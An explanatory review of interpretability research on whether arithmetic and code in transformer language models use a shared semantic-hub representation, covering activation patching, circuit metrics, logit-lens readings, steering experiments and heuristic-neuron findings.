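# Do narrow tasks in language models bypass shared semantic representations?

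## What would it mean for a task to bypass a shared representation?

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and outputs a probability for every possible next word or word fragment. It can usually handle the same question in several formats. For example, the sum of two and five can be written in digits ("2 + 5 ="), in English words ("two plus five equals"), in Spanish, in code, or as part of a story about apples.

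Researchers have found that inputs with the same meaning in different formats tend to produce similar internal states somewhere in the middle of a language model. Such a state is a shared representation. But for narrow sub-tasks, which are small operations with a short, checkable answer, a few specialised parts of the model often seem to do most of the computation, and it is not obvious that those parts use the shared state. If they do not, the task bypasses the shared representation, meaning that the model produces the answer without causally using the representation, even though it is present.

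### From "2 + 5 =" to "7"

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process text in a stack of similar layers. Before the first layer, a tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, the units of the model's fixed vocabulary. "2 + 5 =" becomes roughly four tokens, "2", "+", "5" and "=", though the details differ between models. The model then looks up each token's embedding, which is a vector, or list, of perhaps a few thousand numbers. "5" and "five" have separate embeddings.

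From there on, every token position has its own running vector, the residual stream. Each layer contains an attention block and then an MLP block (short for multilayer perceptron), and each block takes in the residual stream and adds its output back to it. Leaving out some rescaling, one layer does this:

h ← h + attention(h), then h ← h + MLP(h)

An attention block consists of several attention heads, the only parts of the model that move information between positions. The model has to predict the answer from the last position, whose embedding encodes only an equals sign. Some heads must therefore copy information about the 2, the 5 and the plus to that position. A head does this by giving each earlier position a weight and adding a weighted mix of what those positions hold to the last position.

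MLP neurons work within a single position. Each one computes a weighted sum of the numbers in that position's vector, applies a simple nonlinear function to get its activation, and adds a fixed vector scaled by that activation. A neuron that is active for sums near seven might add a vector that raises the scores of "6", "7" and "8". After the last layer, the model converts the final vector at "=" into a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and then turns the logits into probabilities. If the model has computed the sum correctly, "7" has the highest probability.

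Each block adds to the residual stream rather than overwriting it. At layer 20, the vector at "5" still contains the digit's original embedding, unless some block has cancelled it out, along with whatever earlier layers contributed. A head at that layer can read the digit's identity, a richer, format-neutral representation of five, or both. The architecture doesn't force information through a common bottleneck, so a bypass is at least possible.

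### The semantic hub

Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, proposed that a model's early layers map different languages, notations and media into one common space, that the middle layers compute there, and that the last layers convert the result back into the required surface form. The common space is the semantic hub. Their formal version compares similarities, because the raw similarity of two long vectors is hard to interpret. For the running example it requires that

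sim( h("2 + 5"), h("two plus five") ) > sim( h("2 + 5"), h(u) )

where h is the model's state at some layer, sim is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, and u is an unrelated phrase in number words. The hypothesis has a further part: if one language dominates the training data, the shared states should lie close to the vectors for words in that language, whatever the input.

The name comes from the hub-and-spoke model of human semantic memory, introduced in neuroscience in 2007. Lambon Ralph (2014), in *Neurocognitive insights on conceptual knowledge and its breakdown*, contrasts the model with an older view that goes back to Wernicke and Meynert in the nineteenth century. On that view, a concept is the joint activity of many separate traces, with no central store. Tasting an apple, for example, reactivates traces of its look, its name and how to peel it. If this view is right, only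 widespread brain damage should impair concepts in general. Semantic dementia is hard to reconcile with that prediction, because its damage centres on the front of both temporal lobes (the anterior temporal lobes). Patients progressively lose the meaning of both words and pictures, while their perception and everyday memory remain relatively intact. The hub-and-spoke model explains this by placing a hub in that region, connected to "spokes" for the individual senses and for language.

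Whether number tasks bypass shared semantic representations is also a question about people. *Numerical Cognition in Neurodegenerative Disorders* (Macoir, 2026) reviews 47 studies, twelve of which included patients with semantic dementia or its modern diagnostic near-equivalent. Across the disorders, basic number comprehension was often relatively well preserved, while calculation procedures were among the abilities most consistently affected. Profiles varied too much between patients and stages to define a reliable pattern for any one disease. These findings justify asking about arithmetic separately from other knowledge, but they don't establish anything about transformers.

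### Finding a circuit

A circuit is a subset of a model's components that reproduces most of the model's behaviour on one task. In *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) treat the model as a graph. Its nodes are attention heads and MLP blocks, though they could also be single neurons, and its edges run from each node to the later nodes that take in its output. The circuit is the smallest subgraph that still behaves like the whole model on the task.

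The basic tool for finding one is activation patching. A researcher picks a clean prompt, "2 + 5 =", and a corrupted prompt with a different answer, say "2 + 1 =". She runs the model on the corrupted prompt and saves its internal activations. Then she runs the clean prompt, but overwrites one component's activation with the saved value, and measures how far the output moves from 7 towards 3, commonly using the logit of "7" minus the logit of "3". Repeating this for every component shows where the difference between 5 and 1 affects the output.

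Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, call this direction noising, and it tests whether a component is necessary. Denoising patches from the clean run into the corrupted one and tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the answer. The two tests can give different results, as addition shows. Let the corrupted prompt be "4 + 1 =", so that both numbers differ. Noising either number changes the answer from 7. Denoising only the second number turns the problem into 4 + 5 and the answer into 9, so neither number restores the 7 alone. The reverse happens when two components can each produce the answer alone. Noising one of them changes nothing, because the other still produces the answer, while denoising either one restores it.

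This last arrangement matters here because a model could easily have both a direct route from digits to answer and a parallel route through the hub. Some models also contain backup attention heads, which do little until a researcher disables the main ones. Heimersheim and Nanda mention a measurement in which the backups compensated for about 70% of the lost effect.

Patching traces only the difference between two prompts, so it misses components that respond identically to both, however much they contribute. In Heimersheim and Nanda's example, patching in activations from an Italian version of "The Colosseum is in" shows where the model encodes the language, whereas activations from "The Louvre is in" show where it handles the landmark. For sums, swapping "2 + 5" with "2 + 1" changes the value but keeps the format, while swapping it with "two plus five" changes only the format. In *Shared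 circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, de Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026) changed every plus to a minus, which traces the effect of the operation.

Ablation needs no second prompt. The researcher sets a component's activation to zero, or to its average over a dataset, and observes which behaviors fail. The average is slightly more principled, since zero has no special meaning inside a network. Compared with patching, ablation removes everything the component contributes at once and tends to push the model further from its normal states.

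All this is slow. With n prompts and k components, activation patching takes on the order of n × k runs, as *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) points out, and GPT-2 small, a 2019 model that is tiny by present standards, already has 32,491 edges. Attribution patching replaces the separate runs with a slope estimate:

estimated effect of an edge = (z′ − z) · ∇L

Here z and z′ are the sending component's activations in the clean and corrupted runs, and ∇L is the gradient of the loss (the negative of the chosen measure) with respect to the receiving component's input. Scoring all the edges together takes two forward passes and one backward pass.

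The method loses accuracy because it extends a straight line from a single point on a curve. If the curve is flat at that point, even an important edge gets a score near zero. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) compared estimated and true effects on one task and found an R² of 0.27, so the estimates explained only about a quarter of the variation. They also overshot by roughly a factor of two. Hanna and colleagues average the gradient at several points between the corrupted and the clean input, using five in their experiments. The resulting scores correlated with true patching scores at above 0.8 on the tasks they tried.

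### Comparing two circuits

Suppose a researcher has located one circuit for digits and another for number words. Circuit overlap, also known as the Jaccard index or intersection over union, is the number of components in both circuits divided by the number in either:

overlap(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Two circuits of 100 neurons with 40 in common contain 160 distinct neurons, so their overlap is 40/160, or 0.25. Whether that is a lot depends on how large the circuits are relative to the model. Two random selections of 1% of a model's neurons would have an overlap of about 0.005, and two random halves about 0.33.

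Faithfulness measures how much of the model's performance a circuit preserves on its own. The researcher runs the clean prompts, corrupts every edge outside the circuit and computes

faithfulness = (m − b′) / (b − b′)

where m is the score with only the circuit intact, b the full model's score on clean prompts and b′ its score on corrupted ones. Say the logit difference between "7" and "3" is 4 on the clean prompt and −4 on the corrupted one, and the circuit alone gets 3.2. Its faithfulness is 7.2/8, or 0.9.

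Researchers have to average comparisons between a circuit and the full model over many prompts. According to *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026), a match on a single input reveals very little about whether the two compute alike. For example, a circuit that outputs 7 for everything would pass on "2 + 5 =". There is also no agreed standard for measuring faithfulness. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for circuit discovery methods, splits it into two scores, one for how well a circuit performs the task and one for how closely it resembles the full model. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) found that the choice of measure and corruption method could change which components looked important.

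The formula also works across formats. Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026), in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, take the circuit they found for one task, keep its edges clean while the model does another task, and corrupt all other edges. Testing each circuit on the other's task can show an asymmetry that overlap, which is symmetric by construction, cannot. Hanna and colleagues compared a circuit for naming the country of a capital with one for naming the category of a thing ("diamonds, and other" → "gems"). The overlap in nodes was 0.58. The category circuit reached a faithfulness of 0.61 on capitals, but the capitals circuit reached only 0.2 on categories, probably because the category circuit was much larger.

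### Three claims that come apart

Someone who finds a small circuit for "2 + 5 =" might draw three separate conclusions: that the model uses tricks instead of real addition, that the tricks are specific to digits, and that the model's general notion of number plays no part. Each of these can be true while the others are false.

A model can do arithmetic with tricks and still depend on a shared representation. For example, one neuron at the "=" position might be active when one number is odd and the other even, and raise the scores of all odd answers. A second might be active when the first number is between 1 and 3 and the second between 4 and 6, and raise the answers from 5 to 9. A third might be active when both numbers leave a remainder of 2 on division by 3, and raise 1, 4, 7, 10 and so on. None of these neurons adds the numbers, but given 2 and 5, all three are active, and 7 is the only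 answer they all raise. These are called heuristic neurons, and earlier work cited by Kisako and colleagues suggests that arithmetic in real models often relies on heuristics. If the neurons take their input from a middle-layer state that encodes two and five identically for digits and for words, the same heuristics work for every format and depend entirely on the shared representation.

The opposite combination is also possible. A model could do exact column addition, with carrying, on digit tokens and use a different mechanism for number words. The digit procedure would be format-specific but not heuristic, and it would also be a bypass if it took the digit embeddings directly as input.

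People probably most often confuse bypass with format-specificity. A component is format-specific if it matters for a task in one format but not in an equivalent one. Examples are early heads that convert the token "5" into a format-neutral five, and late neurons that convert a format-neutral seven into the token "7" rather than "seven". Ablating them would ruin digit sums and leave word sums intact, even though every answer would pass through the hub. A hub with spokes should contain such components, so finding them is evidence against the hub only if they also do the computation between those two conversions.

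A task could bypass the shared representation without being format-specific. An early neuron might have input weights that match the embeddings of both "5" and "five", and act on either one before any middle-layer state exists. It would then serve both formats without using the shared middle-layer representation. One could object that the neuron's activation is itself a small shared representation, since it is the same for both inputs, though it isn't the one the hypothesis describes. The objection is fair, so "bypass" has no definite meaning until someone specifies which layers, token positions and vector directions make up the state being bypassed.

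### What would count as evidence

To test for heuristics, the researcher would record each neuron's activation over many pairs of numbers, describe the pattern, and then ablate the neurons whose pattern covers certain sums. If the model relies on heuristics, it should get those sums wrong and still get others right. If she instead found an internal quantity such as a carry, and patching it changed the answer exactly as the column method predicts for numbers of any size, that would count against heuristics. Locating a circuit doesn't establish which method the model uses. De Varda and colleagues likewise concede that they can measure whether two formats engage the same units, but cannot infer what those units compute.

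A cross-over test can check whether circuits are format-specific. If they are, ablating the digit circuit should destroy performance on digit sums but spare word sums, ablating the word circuit should do the reverse, and each circuit should have low faithfulness on the other format. The model must be able to add in both formats, or a missing circuit may just reflect a missing ability. High faithfulness in both directions would count against format-specificity. Low overlap between the circuits is weaker evidence than it looks, because both may rely heavily on the same few edges, and a plain count gives those edges no extra weight. Kisako and colleagues raise the same caution based on their comparisons.

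A bypass is harder to establish, because the residual stream holds plenty of information that the current answer does not need. Suppose a researcher trains a probe, a small classifier, to recover the number five from the model's states on digit prompts, and the probe also works on number-word prompts. This shows that the states encode the number in a common form, but not that any later component uses it. High cosine similarity has the same limitation, and it can also have a trivial cause. Wu and colleagues note that "5+3" and "five plus three" would get similar representations even from a method that merely pooled the word embeddings, since digits and their names start out close together. They therefore added interventions to show that changing the shared space changes the output. Even that result holds only for the tasks they tried, and a model could use the shared space for Chinese prose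 but not for single-digit sums.

Cross-format faithfulness does not help either, because only a list of edges passes from one format to the other. All the activations come from the format under test, and the same edges could be transmitting quite different signals. The direct test is to patch the shared part of a middle-layer state from "two plus one equals" into the run on "2 + 5 =", leaving everything else in the digit run unchanged. If the answer moves from 7 towards 3, digit sums use the shared representation. If it stays at 7, a bypass becomes more likely.

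The hardest step is isolating the shared part of the vector. Overwriting the whole vector would wipe out any direct digit route along with the shared one, so the answer would change whether or not the model used the shared representation. The researcher has to estimate which directions in the vector behave alike across formats and patch only those. If the estimate misses some of them, the task will appear to bypass the shared representation even when it doesn't. The patch may also fail for reasons unrelated to the sum, so the researcher needs a control task on which the same patch does change the output.

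Redundancy can also hide a shared route's contribution. If a direct route runs in parallel, noising the shared route may change little even though it normally contributes. Denoising can reveal this by putting the shared part of a "two plus five" state into a run on "2 + 1 =" and checking whether the answer shifts towards 7. If it does, but noising has little effect, the shared route is sufficient but not necessary, and calling this a bypass would be too strong.

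## What is the evidence that arithmetic and code reach a semantic hub?

Most of the direct evidence comes from Wu and colleagues. They gave models text in different languages, arithmetic expressions, Python code, formal descriptions of sentence meaning, images and sounds, and tested whether the middle layers represented each input similarly to matching English text. For text, they mainly used the 32-layer versions of Llama-2 and Llama-3, which were trained mostly on English, and compared them with Baichuan-2, trained mostly on Chinese, and BLOOM, trained on a more even mix of languages. They used LLaVA and Chameleon for images and SALMONN for sounds.

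Wu and colleagues ran all three of their tests on arithmetic. They measured how similar the model's internal states are for matched inputs, read those states with the logit lens, and altered them to see whether the output changed accordingly. They ran only the last two tests on code.

### How similar are matched inputs?

The method is easiest to see with translations. Wu and colleagues took 5,260 pairs of English and Chinese sentences, added "This represents" or its Chinese equivalent to each sentence, and compared the model's states at the last token. The raw cosine similarity rose above 0.8. After they subtracted the average similarity of mismatched pairs, the remainder peaked at roughly 0.25 in the middle layers. BLOOM showed the same pattern, although no single language dominates its training data.

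The arithmetic test used 1,123 sums and products, all with results below 100 and a single-digit second number. It compared every expression in digits with every expression in English words and sorted the pairs into exact translations ("5+3" and "five plus three"), different expressions with the same value ("5+3" and "two plus six"), and expressions with different values. Raw similarities lay between about 0.3 and 0.7. Exact translations were more similar than the other pairs by up to about 0.2 in the early-middle layers, but this advantage shrank to almost nothing by the end of the model.

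The similar embeddings of "5" and "five" could explain the result for exact translations, so the same-value pairs are more interesting. "5+3" and "two plus six" share no numbers, but their states were more similar than those of expressions with different values. If the shared value of 8 is the reason, the model has computed both sums by that point and encoded the results in a common form.

However, a model that encoded only the rough size of the first number, and never added anything, could produce the same ordering. Because the second number is always a single digit, two sums with the same value must have first numbers within eight of each other, like 61 + 9 and 69 + 1. The first numbers of two randomly chosen sums differ by about 30 on average. A smaller concern is that the same-value average may include exact translations, which would slightly inflate it. The 13,293 same-value pairs and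 the 1,247,836 different-value pairs add up to exactly 1,123 squared, which is every possible pair, so the same-value count must include the 1,123 exact translations.

Wu and colleagues used a much stricter control for formal semantics. They matched sentences such as "Eleanor sold Evelyn the cake" with logical structures that specify who sold what to whom, then swapped the two names in the structure, which kept all the words but made the meaning wrong. The correct structure was still closer to the sentence than the swapped one, though BLOOM did little better than chance. The arithmetic equivalent would test whether "9 − 4" is closer to "nine minus four" than to "four minus nine". Their arithmetic expressions included no subtraction, so they couldn't run this test.

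Code was never given a similarity test of this kind. Wu and colleagues considered pairing functions with their English specifications, but found the correspondence too loose to show up as similar states, which is a kind of negative result. Diera, Galke Poech and Tichy (2026), in *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models*, also found problems with comparing code and English. They examined three code models on competitive-programming problems solved in eleven programming languages. Randomly paired programs had an average cosine similarity of at least 0.74 in every layer of every model. In one model, a programming language's closeness to English correlated with the average length of its programs, with a coefficient of up to 0.96. Both problems are serious for comparisons between code and English. They matter less for arithmetic, because Wu and colleagues subtracted a baseline,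 which largely corrects for the high similarity of random pairs, and because short arithmetic expressions barely vary in length.

Diera and colleagues also tested whether they could match an English problem description to its own program among 100 candidates. They first learned a rotation that maps both into the space of a third programming language. With Ruby, the best choice, the mean reciprocal rank was 0.141, where 1 means the right program always comes first. Random ordering would give about 0.05, so the match is better than chance but weak, and it was weaker still without the learned rotation. They consider the results compatible with a semantic hub whose influence is uneven, but note that the results don't show that the model uses the hub while it writes code.

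### Reading a middle layer with the logit lens

The logit lens, which a blogger called nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, treats an intermediate state as if it were the final one. Take the prompt "8=5+", to which the correct continuation is "3". Normally the state at "+" passes through all 32 layers before the model turns it into logits, by multiplying it by an output matrix O with one vector per token, and then into probabilities, with the softmax function. With the logit lens, a researcher takes the state h at layer 20, say, and does those last two steps immediately:

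p(token) = softmax(O h)

If "three" gets a high probability, the state at layer 20 points in much the same direction as the output vector for "three". For a comparison between two tokens the softmax drops out, and what remains is

log p("three") − log p("3") = h · (o₍three₎ − o₍3₎)

where o is a token's output vector. So the comparison depends only on the part of the state that distinguishes the word from the digit.

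The technique needs no training, but it assumes that middle layers use the same coordinates as the last one. *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (2026) notes that this assumption is often false and instead uses the tuned lens, which learns a separate correction for each layer. *The Latin Substrate* (2026), a study of how models choose between scripts, treats logit-lens readings as a sign of what one can decode from a state, not as direct causal evidence.

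Wu and colleagues gave Llama-3 the beginnings of 1,000 Chinese Wikipedia sentences and compared the probabilities of the next Chinese token and its English translation at different layers. In the early layers, neither was more probable than chance. From layer 17 until layer 31, the English token was much more probable than the Chinese one, which overtook it only at the very end.

In arithmetic prompts like "8=5+", the word "three" and the digit "3" had similar probabilities until about layer 25, after which the digit dominated. The hypothesis predicts that the English word should be more probable in the middle layers, as it was for Chinese. The similar probabilities could mean that the state encodes the number three in a form common to both tokens. They could also mean that neither token has much probability yet, and the arithmetic comparison lacks the chance baseline that would rule this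 out.

Wu and colleagues also plotted the path of the states through the layers in two dimensions, and it passed through the region of the English number words. However, they chose those two dimensions to spread out the output vectors of twenty number tokens. Two states at the same point in the plot can be far apart in the thousands of dimensions it leaves out.

For code, the lens often showed English words where the correct next token was a symbol. Wu and colleagues examined 6,923 commas in Python lists. After "[1.0, 2.0," the correct continuation is another number, but in Llama-2's middle layers "and" was more probable, as if the list were part of an English sentence. "And" was also more probable than "or" and "not". This may only reflect how often "and" follows a comma in English prose. A fairer baseline would be the probability of "and" after commas that don't separate list items.

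Their second code experiment is better. The Python function range has arguments named "start", "end" and "step", but programmers normally write only their values. At 540 such argument positions across many functions, Llama-2's representations in the early and middle layers were mostly closer to the argument's name than to the value the model was about to write, even though the name usually wasn't in the prompt. This indicates that the model encodes the next item's role in a form close to the English word for that role. It doesn't show how the model works out the value.

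### Is the hub in English?

The strongest version of the idea is that a model translates its input into English, reasons in English and translates the result back. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) calls this the pivot hypothesis. The evidence for it began with *Do Llamas Work in English?* (2024), in which Wendler and colleagues applied the logit lens to Llama-2 on tasks such as translating the French "fleur" into Chinese. The English word for the answer tended to become probable in the middle layers before the Chinese one did. They interpreted the middle layers as holding concepts, which lie closer to English tokens than to others because of a bias in the concept space. They didn't conclude that the model literally translates into English first.

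Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025), in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, found English-like states for meaning-bearing words in French, German, Dutch and Mandarin sentences. Steering also worked better with vectors computed from English than with vectors from the language of the text. They concluded that models make key decisions in a space shaped heavily by English.

Training data seems to determine the hub's language. Wu and colleagues found that when Baichuan-2 processed English sentences, its middle layers were closer to Chinese. BLOOM had no clear intermediate language, and the tokens nearest its middle-layer states were mostly symbols without an obvious meaning. But BLOOM still gave a sentence and its translation similar states, so a hub can exist without being in any particular language.

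A more recent experiment suggests that part of the English signal isn't about content. Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Language Defaults Before Content*, chose texts that a model translates well in one direction and badly in another, then copied the state at the last prompt token from the good run into the bad one, one layer at a time. In Gemma-3-4B, which has 34 layers, copying the state at layer 16 from a run with an English target switched most outputs into English. The score against the English reference translation rose by 28.5 points on a 100-point scale, whether the copied state came from the same text or an unrelated one. Content began to matter at layer 17. There, in runs that were already producing the right language, copying a state from the same text gave a score 4.4 points higher than copying one from a different text. When the target was a language other than English, the switch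 mostly came at layers 22 to 24.

The same order appeared in Qwen3.5-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, though the stages were less sharply separated in Llama. So when the logit lens shows English words halfway through a model, part of what it picks up may be a default output language unrelated to the text's meaning. Qian and Scherrer patched only the last position, and other positions may behave differently. Their findings weaken the inference from English tokens to English reasoning, but they don't count against a shared space for content, because the useful content at layer 17 came from a run in another source language.

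The shared space that code reaches may be readable in programming keywords as well as in English. Kargaran and colleagues (2025), in *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models*, found that both English words and programming keywords became probable in the later half of the model before the expected token overtook them. *Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs* (2025) found language-neutral "concept layers" in the middle of code models, along with neurons specialised for single programming languages.

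### Steering with English words

To show that the shared space is more than a "vestigial byproduct" of training, Wu and colleagues used English to change middle-layer states and checked whether outputs in other formats changed accordingly. They usually took the difference between the vectors for two English words, scaled it by a constant, and added it to the state at one layer. For images, they replaced the states instead.

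| Input | Model and layer | Direction taken from English | Largest reported effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Llama-3, layer 25; Llama-2, layer 30 | "three" to "two" | Over 90% of 846 sums changed as intended |
| Python code | Llama-2, layer 17 | "end" to "start" | 67% of 159 calls changed from range(end) to range(0, end) |
| Images | Chameleon, best layer | One colour word to another | Over 80% of 48 colour combinations |
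| Animal sounds | SALMONN, layer 13 | A mammal to a non-mammal, and the reverse | Probability of "mammal" moved within a band of about 0.15 |
| Spanish text | Llama-3, layer 17 | "Bad" to "Good" | Sentiment score rose from 0.143 to 0.159 |
| Chinese text | Llama-3, layer 17 | "Bad" to "Good" | Sentiment score rose from 0.178 to 0.179 |

The sentiment results are weaker than their description as "consistently successful" suggests. The standard deviations across repeated runs were between 0.02 and 0.04, larger than either change in the table. Steering Chinese text towards positive sentiment with Chinese words slightly lowered the score in Llama-3. In Llama-2 it raised the score from 0.223 to 0.359, but average perplexity, a measure of how unnatural the text is, rose from about 15 to 546. The image experiment is more convincing because a general push towards a colour word would have failed it.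 Each image had two colours, and Wu and colleagues altered only one of them and counted a success only if the model also named the other correctly.

In the code experiment, steering Llama-2 towards "start" made it write out an argument that it could have omitted. In Python, range(5) and range(0, 5) produce the same numbers, so the steering changed how the model expressed the program but not what the program computes. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the model uses the hub to work out what code does.

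Only the arithmetic experiment changes the model's answer. The prompt "4=1+" gives the total, and the model must supply the missing 3. Wu and colleagues used the final states of English prompts such as "Eight equals to five plus", which "three" completes, to get a direction from "three" to "two". Adding this direction at the "+" made the model write 2 instead of 3. The model then continued with "+1", giving "4=1+2+1", which is correct. The researchers took this correction as a sign that the steering affected the model's reasoning and not just its next token.

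The correction probably has a simpler cause. Once the model has written 2, its input is "4=1+2", and a model that can do small sums might well add "+1" without steering. Giving the unmodified model "4=1+2" and counting how often it continues with "+1" would test this, but Wu and colleagues don't report that control.

### Used, or only left over?

The best remaining evidence that arithmetic uses the hub is that steering changes the digit the model outputs. But the steering happens at layer 25 of 32, and the model may have already computed the answer, 3, by then. Adding "two" minus "three" at that layer could change the finished answer without affecting the computation that produced it.

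Wu and colleagues partly anticipated this. For arithmetic, they used states from inside the model instead of the words' output vectors, because "two" minus "three" is likely to resemble "2" minus "3" in the output vectors, and the steering would then work for a trivial reason. But a late-layer state that is about to produce "three" presumably also contains much of the output direction for "three", so this only reduces the problem. *Does the Workspace Do the Work?* (2026) cites the MIB benchmark for the general hazard that a variable correlated with the output can be mistaken for an intermediate step.

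Similar output vectors could also explain the logit-lens result. "3" and "three" occur in similar contexts, so training should give them similar output vectors. A state that is about to produce "3" will then also lie near "three", whether or not any later component uses this similarity. Training mostly on English prose would strengthen the effect without making English number words part of the calculation.

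In at least one case, a model seems to make little use of number structure in the layer where that structure is clearest. *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (2026) studied how a model encodes the size of numbers when it compares them. The structure was clearest at layer 23, but changing the state there along the size direction had only 1.22 times the effect of a random change. Earlier layers, where the structure was less clear, did affect the comparison, but only by 2.8 percentage points from a baseline of 78.6%. Because the study tested comparison rather than addition, it doesn't show that the hub is unused for sums.

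In MIT's *Like human brains, large language models reason about diverse data* (2025), Wu gives efficiency as a reason to expect a hub. Thousands of languages share a great deal of common-sense and factual knowledge, so a model doesn't need to store it separately for each. This argument is persuasive for facts about the world but much less so for single-digit addition, which has only a hundred cases, so a second copy takes little storage. De Varda and colleagues find only modest overlap between the circuits for digit sums and word sums. Wu and colleagues also doubt that number words are a good basis for arithmetic, citing the Danish word for 92, "tooghalvfems", which is built as 2 + (5 − 0.5) × 20.

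Wu and colleagues steered arithmetic only at the position where the model writes its answer. A more telling experiment would steer one of the numbers being added. In "2 + 5 =", a researcher could shift the middle-layer state at the "5" from "five" towards "four", using a direction taken from English sentences that mention those numbers without adding them. If the answer changed to 6, the sum would depend on a representation shared with English words. Late steering towards an answer token couldn't explain the change, because the steering direction wouldn't encode 6.

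## How do language models compute a simple sum?

To judge whether a sum depends on the semantic hub, we need to know where in the model the answer first appears and what information goes into it. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch et al., 2024) traced the computation to single neurons in Llama3-8B and repeated the main experiments on Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. It concluded that the models use a "bag of heuristics", in which many neurons each apply a crude rule that fits a large number of answers, and the model outputs the answer with the most combined support. The models neither follow a general procedure, such as column subtraction, nor look up memorised answers, according to the paper. Other researchers have found more orderly methods in similar models, though their accounts conflict less than the titles of their papers suggest.

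### Where the answer appears

Each prompt consisted of two numbers from 0 to 300, an operator and an equals sign, as in "226 − 68 =". The prompts covered the four basic operations, with division rounded down to a whole number. Every number and every answer had to be a single token, which limited answers to about 1,000 in the Llama models and 520 in the other two. Each number therefore has its own embedding, and nothing in the vocabulary connects "226" to "2" or "6". If a neuron responds to the last digit of 226, the model must have learned during training that 226 ends in a 6.

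Nikankin and colleagues used 100 correctly solved prompts per operator to find the circuit and another 100 to test it. Llama3-8B solves 97% of addition prompts of this kind and 96% of subtraction prompts. GPT-J solves only 23% of the additions and 9% of the subtractions, and Pythia-6.9B solves 30% and 4%, so the results for those two models apply only to the minority of problems they solve.

To find the circuit, the researchers patched in one component at a time from an unrelated sum, such as "21 + 17 =". With P for a probability before patching and P* for the same probability afterwards, they measured

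effect = ½ [ (P*(38) − P(38)) / P(38) + (P(158) − P*(158)) / P*(158) ]

If a patch doubles the probability of 38 and halves that of 158, the effect is 1.

Only six attention heads were enough for addition, subtraction and division, while multiplication needed 20. Together with the MLP blocks, these heads reached a faithfulness of 0.90 for multiplication and at least 0.96 for the other operations. Three of the heads are used for all four operators. One in layer 2 copies information about the operator to the "=" position, one in layer 15 copies information about the second number there, and one in layer 16 copies information about the first. Nikankin and colleagues then blocked all earlier attention into the positions these heads copy from, so that the state at "68" could contain nothing from "226" or the minus sign. The circuit performed as well as before, so the heads copy information about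 each token by itself.

Probes trained to pick the correct answer out of 1,000 possibilities succeeded only at the "=" position, and only from layer 16 of 32 onwards. The MLP blocks in the second half of the model therefore seem to produce the answer. This strengthens the doubt about the steering experiment by Wu and colleagues, who altered Llama-3's sums at layer 25. If the answer appears at a similar layer on their prompts, it had already been present for about nine layers when they intervened.

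### A bag of heuristics

In those later MLP blocks, 200 neurons per layer, about 1.5% of the total, were enough for high faithfulness. That makes 3,200 neurons per operator in Llama3-8B. The sets for two operators had an average overlap of 0.54. Nikankin and colleagues consider this low and analyse each operator separately, but for sets of equal size it means that two operators share about 70% of their neurons on average.

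They plotted each neuron's activation for every pair of numbers and applied the logit lens to its output vector to see which answers the neuron makes more likely. They identified five types of heuristic by inspecting the plots.

| Type | When the neuron is active | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Range | One of the numbers, or the result, lies in an interval | Result between 150 and 180 |
| Modulo | One of the numbers, or the result, leaves a certain remainder | Result divisible by 8 |
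| Digit pattern | One of the numbers, or the result, has certain digits in certain places | A 1 in the hundreds place and a 2 in the units place |
| Identical operands | The two numbers are equal | Raises "0" in subtraction |
| Multi-result (division only) | The result is one of two to four unrelated numbers | Result is 4, 5 or 7 |

A neuron that responds to both numbers usually raises the probability of the matching answers directly. A neuron that responds to only one number often cannot, because a first number of 226, for example, rules out very few answers. Its output vector tends to encode information for later layers instead.

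In "226 − 68 =", a neuron in layer 24 of Llama3-8B is active because the result is between 150 and 180, and it raises the logits of all 31 answers in that range. To illustrate how such a neuron can help produce a single answer, suppose two more neurons are active. These two are hypothetical, but their types are in the table. One raises the logits of all answers that end in 8, and the other raises the logits of all answers that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. In this example, each of the three neurons adds 3 to the logits it raises.

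| Answer | Between 150 and 180 | Ends in 8 | Remainder 2 | Added to logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 158 | Yes | Yes | Yes | 9 |
| 168 | Yes | Yes | No | 6 |
| 155 | Yes | No | Yes | 6 |
| 188 | No | Yes | Yes | 6 |
| 157 | Yes | No | No | 3 |

Only 158 fits all three rules, but 44 other answers below 1,000 fit two of them. If all answers start out equal, 158 gets a probability of only 24%. With two neurons of each kind, 158's lead over those 44 answers doubles from 3 to 6, and its probability rises to 90%. A reliable answer therefore requires many overlapping rules, but none of them has to be precise.

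Nikankin and colleagues labeled neurons automatically. For each rule, they counted the prompts that fit it, took the same number of prompts on which the neuron had its strongest effect, and assigned the label if the two groups overlapped by at least 60%. This method labeled 91% of the important neurons. The threshold is demanding only for narrow rules. Half of all prompts have an even first number, so a neuron with no connection to evenness would still reach about 50% overlap on that rule.

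The ablations are better evidence. Removing all neurons of one heuristic reduced accuracy more on prompts that fit the rule than on prompts that did not. Accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%. The loss was not larger partly because each prompt fits several rules, and the remaining heuristics still promote the correct answer. In a second experiment, the researchers chose which neurons to remove for each prompt, based on all the rules that the prompt and its correct answer satisfied. Accuracy fell much further than when they removed the same number of neurons from unrelated heuristics.

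The errors also loosely fit this account. In a comparison of 50 correctly answered and 50 incorrectly answered prompts, the incorrectly answered ones had more associated heuristic neurons on average, so a shortage of rules does not explain the errors. But those neurons contributed slightly less in total to the correct answer's logit on the incorrectly answered prompts. Some neurons stay inactive on prompts that fit their rule, and some raise the correct answer's logit too little.

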